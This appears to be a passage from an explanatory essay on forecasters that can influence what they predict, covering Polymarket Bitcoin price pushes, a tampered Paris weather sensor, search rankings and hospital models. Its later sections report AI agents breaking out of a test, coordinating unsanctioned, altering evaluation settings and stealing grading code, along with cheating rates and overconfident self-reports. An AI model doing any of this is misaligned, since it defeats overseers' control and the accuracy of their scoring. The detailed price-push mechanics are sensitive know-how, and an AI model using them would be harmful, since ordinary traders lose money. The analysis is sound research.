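Nights and weekends suit a manipulator because fewer people are trading, so the same amount of money moves the price further.

The second row shows why a push can be profitable. Suppose a trader buys 10,000 contracts on the unlikely side at 5 cents each, for $500. They return $100 on average if the chance of winning is 1 percent, and $3,400 if it is 34 percent. The push is therefore worth making if it costs less than $3,300. Its cost is the trader's loss from buying Bitcoin at a raised price and selling it after the price falls back. A trader who pushed at random moments would probably succeed less often, since the 34 percent figure comes from pushes that were large for their window.

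The manipulator's bet comes true more often, but the market's forecast becomes less accurate. If the market forecasts a 95 percent chance for the likely side, its expected squared error is about 0.01 when that side wins 99 percent of the time and about 0.31 when it wins 66 percent of the time.

Dai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which manipulators left prediction-market prices accurate or distorted them only briefly. Those manipulators were trading in the prediction market itself, where others could bet against them. Oesterheld and colleagues found that small traders gain little by steering, but that finding also concerns influence through the market's price. Neither result rules out manipulation through a separate action, such as buying Bitcoin on another exchange.

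### Who made the money

Polymarket records each trade on a public blockchain under the trader's wallet, a pseudonymous account. Dai and colleagues identified 821 wallets as manipulators, about one in 300 of those that traded the contract. Over two months these wallets made $8.2 million in the windows with large pushes and broke even in the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the same windows, and market makers, professionals who stand ready to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million.

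The researchers chose these wallets by their profits and did not observe anyone's intentions. Some owners may have been lucky or gained from someone else's push. The evidence that late trading overturned bets does not depend on the choice of wallets, but it could also have an innocent explanation. A market maker who has sold contracts that pay if Bitcoin rises might buy Bitcoin to cover the risk. Dai and colleagues reject this because a contract that is almost certain to pay barely changes in value when Bitcoin moves a little, so the market maker has almost no risk to cover. Yet late pushes overturned a third of such bets. A market maker would also buy gradually during the window instead of all at once in the final seconds.

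Some forecasters who could change the outcome did so, although most wallets show no sign of it. Many of their owners probably lacked the money or speed to push the price. Even those who could had a reason to hold back at times. In Dai and colleagues' mathematical model, the more often late purchases come from manipulators, the less Binance's market makers raise their price in response, so the most profitable plan is to push only some of the time. An auditor who saw no push in a few windows could not conclude that the trader would never make one.

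### When a push stopped paying

Polymarket originally settled the contract using Bitcoin's price at a single moment. In August 2026 it switched to an average over time, which from August 14 covered the last 60 seconds. To raise that average by $10, a trader has to raise the price by $60 for ten seconds or by $10 for the whole minute.

After the switch, most signs of manipulation disappeared, and the remaining pushes did not help the underdog win. Dai and colleagues applied their rule to the 79 days before the switch and identified 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in the windows with large pushes. In an equally long period after the switch, the same wallets made $8,000. Part of that drop may be due to chance, because the researchers had picked the wallets for their earlier profits. Publicity may also have discouraged some traders, since Bloomberg had reported on the study in July. But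 the traders did not appear to adapt by spreading their pushes over the full minute, as they might have if that had still been profitable.

A longer window also seems to discourage traders from pushing the price. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same settlement rule as the original five-minute one, but late trading grew by only about 7 percent at its closes, with no detectable effect on the price. One reason is that Bitcoin has more time to move away from its starting price. If it drifts at random, it typically ends about 1.7 times as far away after fifteen minutes as after five, so a push of a given size decides the bet roughly 40 percent less often. The observed difference between the two contracts is much larger, perhaps because people stop pushing once the expected gain falls below the cost.

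In both comparisons, traders could still buy Bitcoin and still wanted to win their bets. But pushing the price could achieve more in some cases than in others, and how much traders pushed it closely tracked this difference.

### A thermometer in Paris

Changing the record of an event can be much easier than changing the event. Polymarket takes bets on the temperature in Paris. According to Euronews (2026), it reportedly settles them using a single sensor, owned by the national weather service Météo-France, near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport. On April 6, 2026, the sensor's reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes and crossed 22°C, while other sources showed different figures. One user had bet heavily on more than 21°C, although the consensus was 18°C.

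A second spike followed later that month, though reports differ on its date and on the winnings. Euronews dates it to April 19 and puts the profit from the first spike at almost €30,000, while a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT dates it to April 15 and gives winnings of $14,000 and $20,000. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that Météo-France technicians examined the data and inspected the station, and that the service then complained to the airport police of tampering with an automated data system.

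Rumors that somebody had used a hair dryer on the sensor remained unverified in April. If they are true, this is a clear example of record tampering, because the air over Paris did not warm. Averaging over several stations would make such tampering harder, since with five sensors, a false rise of 4°C at one raises the average by only 0.8°C.

### How far a platform can move people

The Bitcoin traders had to spend money to move the price. A large online platform can influence people just by rearranging what it shows them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's formula for this influence, or performative power, is

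P = the maximum over actions f of: average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) describes what person u does now, z_f(u) describes what the same person would do if the firm took action f, and dist measures how different the two are. Because P is the largest effect of any action open to the firm, an experiment on one action gives a lower bound on P. The bound can be useful even if nobody understands why people react as they do.

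Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured such an effect for search engines. They wrote a browser extension that reordered the results page on randomly chosen searches before the page appeared. The 85 participants knew about the study but could not tell whether the extension had changed the order on any given search. From September 2023 to January 2024, the researchers collected about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

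People clicked on Google's top result 43 percent of the time when it appeared first and 24 percent of the time when the extension moved it to second place. Google's performative power over clicks on that result was therefore at least 0.19 for these participants. Moving the result to third place lowered the rate by 27 percentage points. Advertisements or shopping boxes above the results, combined with a drop of one place, removed 66 percent of the top result's clicks.

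The participants may not be typical, because the researchers recruited them personally. But Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the European Commission had reported a similar-sized effect in Britain for a drop of two places.

The result shown first got the most clicks on average in every order the researchers tried. If a search engine put the result with the most predicted clicks first, its forecast would therefore usually come true, even if that result was only the second or third best. Google's original first choice still contained real information, because it got more clicks in first place than the alternatives did there. The ranking is both a forecast of what people want and a cause of what they click on, and clicks recorded under one fixed ranking don't separate the two.

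In this experiment, the researchers changed the order. As evidence that a company has used such power, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite the Google Shopping case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services in its search results and displaying its own service in a prominent box. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Using assumed but plausible traffic figures, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner estimate that Google could influence about 30 percent of visits to a competing service.

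The Google Shopping case is good evidence that a firm with the power to steer people will sometimes use it. It is weaker evidence that firms steer people to improve their predictions, because Google's incentive was to gain visitors for its shopping service rather than to make clicks more predictable. A platform whose income depended on accurate predictions could steer people in a similar way, and it would have a reason to make their behavior more predictable.

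### Predictions that doctors act on

In hospitals, a forecaster may influence the outcome only because other people trust it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe models that estimate a patient's risk of dying. If the estimate is high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment and provide only supportive care, and the patient may die as a result. They contrast these with models that predict which patients will soon return to the hospital, where a high estimate can lead to extra care that keeps the patient at home.

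Fybish and Susnjak use both as general illustrations and do not measure the effect at any particular hospital. To illustrate the effect on the models' scores with invented numbers, suppose the first model gives a group of patients a 90 percent risk of death. With full treatment, 60 percent would die, but doctors withdraw treatment and 95 percent die. The second model correctly gives another group a 60 percent risk of returning, but extra care cuts the actual rate to 20 percent.

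| | Forecast | Rate if nobody reacts | Expected squared error | Rate after doctors react | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 90% | 60% | 0.33 | 95% | 0.05 |
| Return to hospital | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 20% | 0.32 |

Judged by accuracy in use, the model that was wrong about its patients looks much better than the one that was right. A hospital that relied on this measure would keep the first and replace the second, even though the first contributed to deaths and the second prevented readmissions. Retraining would make matters worse, because the next version would learn that such patients nearly always die.

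This would be steering by selection, so the example says nothing about whether a model would plan it.

A hospital could discover the effect by recording each estimate along with the treatment and the result. But according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, analysts may be unable to separate the effect of the estimate from the effect of the illness using these records alone if the software always gives the same estimate for the same kind of patient and the estimate varies smoothly with the patient's condition. Randomly varying the estimates would solve this, but few hospitals would do it when the decision is whether to continue life support.

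### AI agents and their evaluations

AI agents have exceeded the limits of their assigned tasks in ways that resemble the case of the trader and the thermometer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluators scored the test, rather than stealing the answers.

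In *AI #195* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account of agents that went beyond finding out how a score works. On July 19, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. This is closer to record tampering, because an evaluation's settings can affect its score.

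These agents were trying to do well on a task that didn't involve forecasting. The incidents are still relevant to forecasters because withholding the means to act prevents steering only if the barriers hold, and here large numbers of agents got around them together. A forecaster built from the same kind of model might be able to reach its own scoring records. The incidents don't show whether it would try, because an agent in a cybersecurity test has spent the whole session looking for ways into computers.

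A model's behavior depends on more than opportunity. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

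Given the same scenarios, one model cheated about 80 times as often as another, and two models from the same company differed by a factor of eight, so something in how developers build and train each model evidently makes a large difference. These rates measure cheating on tasks, not how often the models would manipulate an event they had forecast. Even a low rate can matter for a forecaster in heavy use. If the behavior carried over to forecasting, a system with a 0.8 percent rate that made 1,000 forecasts a day would cheat about eight times a day.

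### Exploiting data without changing them

Forecasting agents can also find unintended shortcuts. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave AI agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and asked them to build a forecasting model. A separate program scored the model on the next 360 months, which the agents could not see.

In one version of the experiment, Liu created the random part of the returns by drawing stretches from a limited pool of real data, so the same sequences recurred. Some models that the agents submitted detected these repeated sequences and used them to forecast the next return. This also worked in the hidden months, because the sequences recurred there too. In runs by one agent, GPT-6.1 Terra, Liu identified 19 such cases under neutral instructions, 17 when the agent was told that earlier research had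 found a real pattern, and five when it was told that forecasting was very unlikely to work.

The agents learned an unintended flaw in the data rather than steering the outcome. They could not change the data or affect the scoring months, so the result doesn't show that they would refrain from steering if they could. They were like a bettor who notices that a thermometer always reads too high in the afternoon and bets accordingly, whereas the suspected bettor in Paris may have heated one.

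In Liu's main experiments, which used random returns without repeated sequences, forecasters could also look better than they were by claiming an advantage they didn't have. Each agent had to judge whether its model would beat a simple forecast, the average of all past returns. On 110 samples with no pattern to find, the four agents said their model would win 16 to 44 percent of the time, while a standard statistical test found a pattern in 8 percent of the samples. Adding one sentence that asked for significance at the 5 percent level lowered the rate of false claims to between 0 and 3 percent for three of the agents. It also made them miss many real patterns.

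When those three agents did predict success, they gave it an average probability of 59 to 69 percent, but their models won only 35 to 48 percent of the time. An agent can be overconfident in this way without tampering with anything or having access to the world. The overconfidence disappears from the record only when someone else does the scoring, so Liu suggests that researchers let the agent submit a forecast and then apply their own rule to data the agent has never seen.

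### Models that trade in live markets

A language model that trades on a prediction market forecasts undecided events, but not every such market tests whether the model would try to change the outcome. A model that bets a few thousand dollars on a national election has almost no way to affect the result, so its honest trading there is about as uninformative on this question as an honest forecast of last year's election.

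By contrast, in the median window for the five-minute Bitcoin contract, traders exchanged about $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, or about $105,000 every ten seconds if spread evenly. A model with $10,000 and accounts on both markets could have placed a final order equal to about a tenth of the usual ten-second trading volume, and perhaps a larger share at night. It would have needed only a bet and a second trade a few minutes later, without persuasion, hidden messages or a long plan.

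Programs may already operate some of the wallets that Dai and colleagues identified, since trading in the last ten seconds of a window, day and night, suits a program better than a person. But the wallet alone isn't enough to tell what operates it, and a simple program written to push the price would only be evidence about its programmer's aims. To be evidence about whether forecasters start influencing outcomes, the program would have to be a model that was given the goal of forecasting well or making money and worked out for itself that it could do so by pushing the price.

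A model's profits also would not show whether it predicted the outcome or influenced it. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and has a 60 percent chance of paying $1. Ignoring the cost of any Bitcoin purchase, the expected profit is 10 cents whether the model recognized that chance or raised it from 50 to 60 percent by buying Bitcoin late. An auditor would need to see the model's Bitcoin trades as well as its bets to tell the difference.

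Polymarket's rule change suggests a cleaner comparison, in which researchers could let the same model trade contracts that settle on a single price and contracts that settle on a one-minute average. A model that profits by forecasting should do about equally well on both, while one that profits by pushing the price should make its money on the single-price contracts and, like the 921 wallets, almost nothing on the averaged ones.
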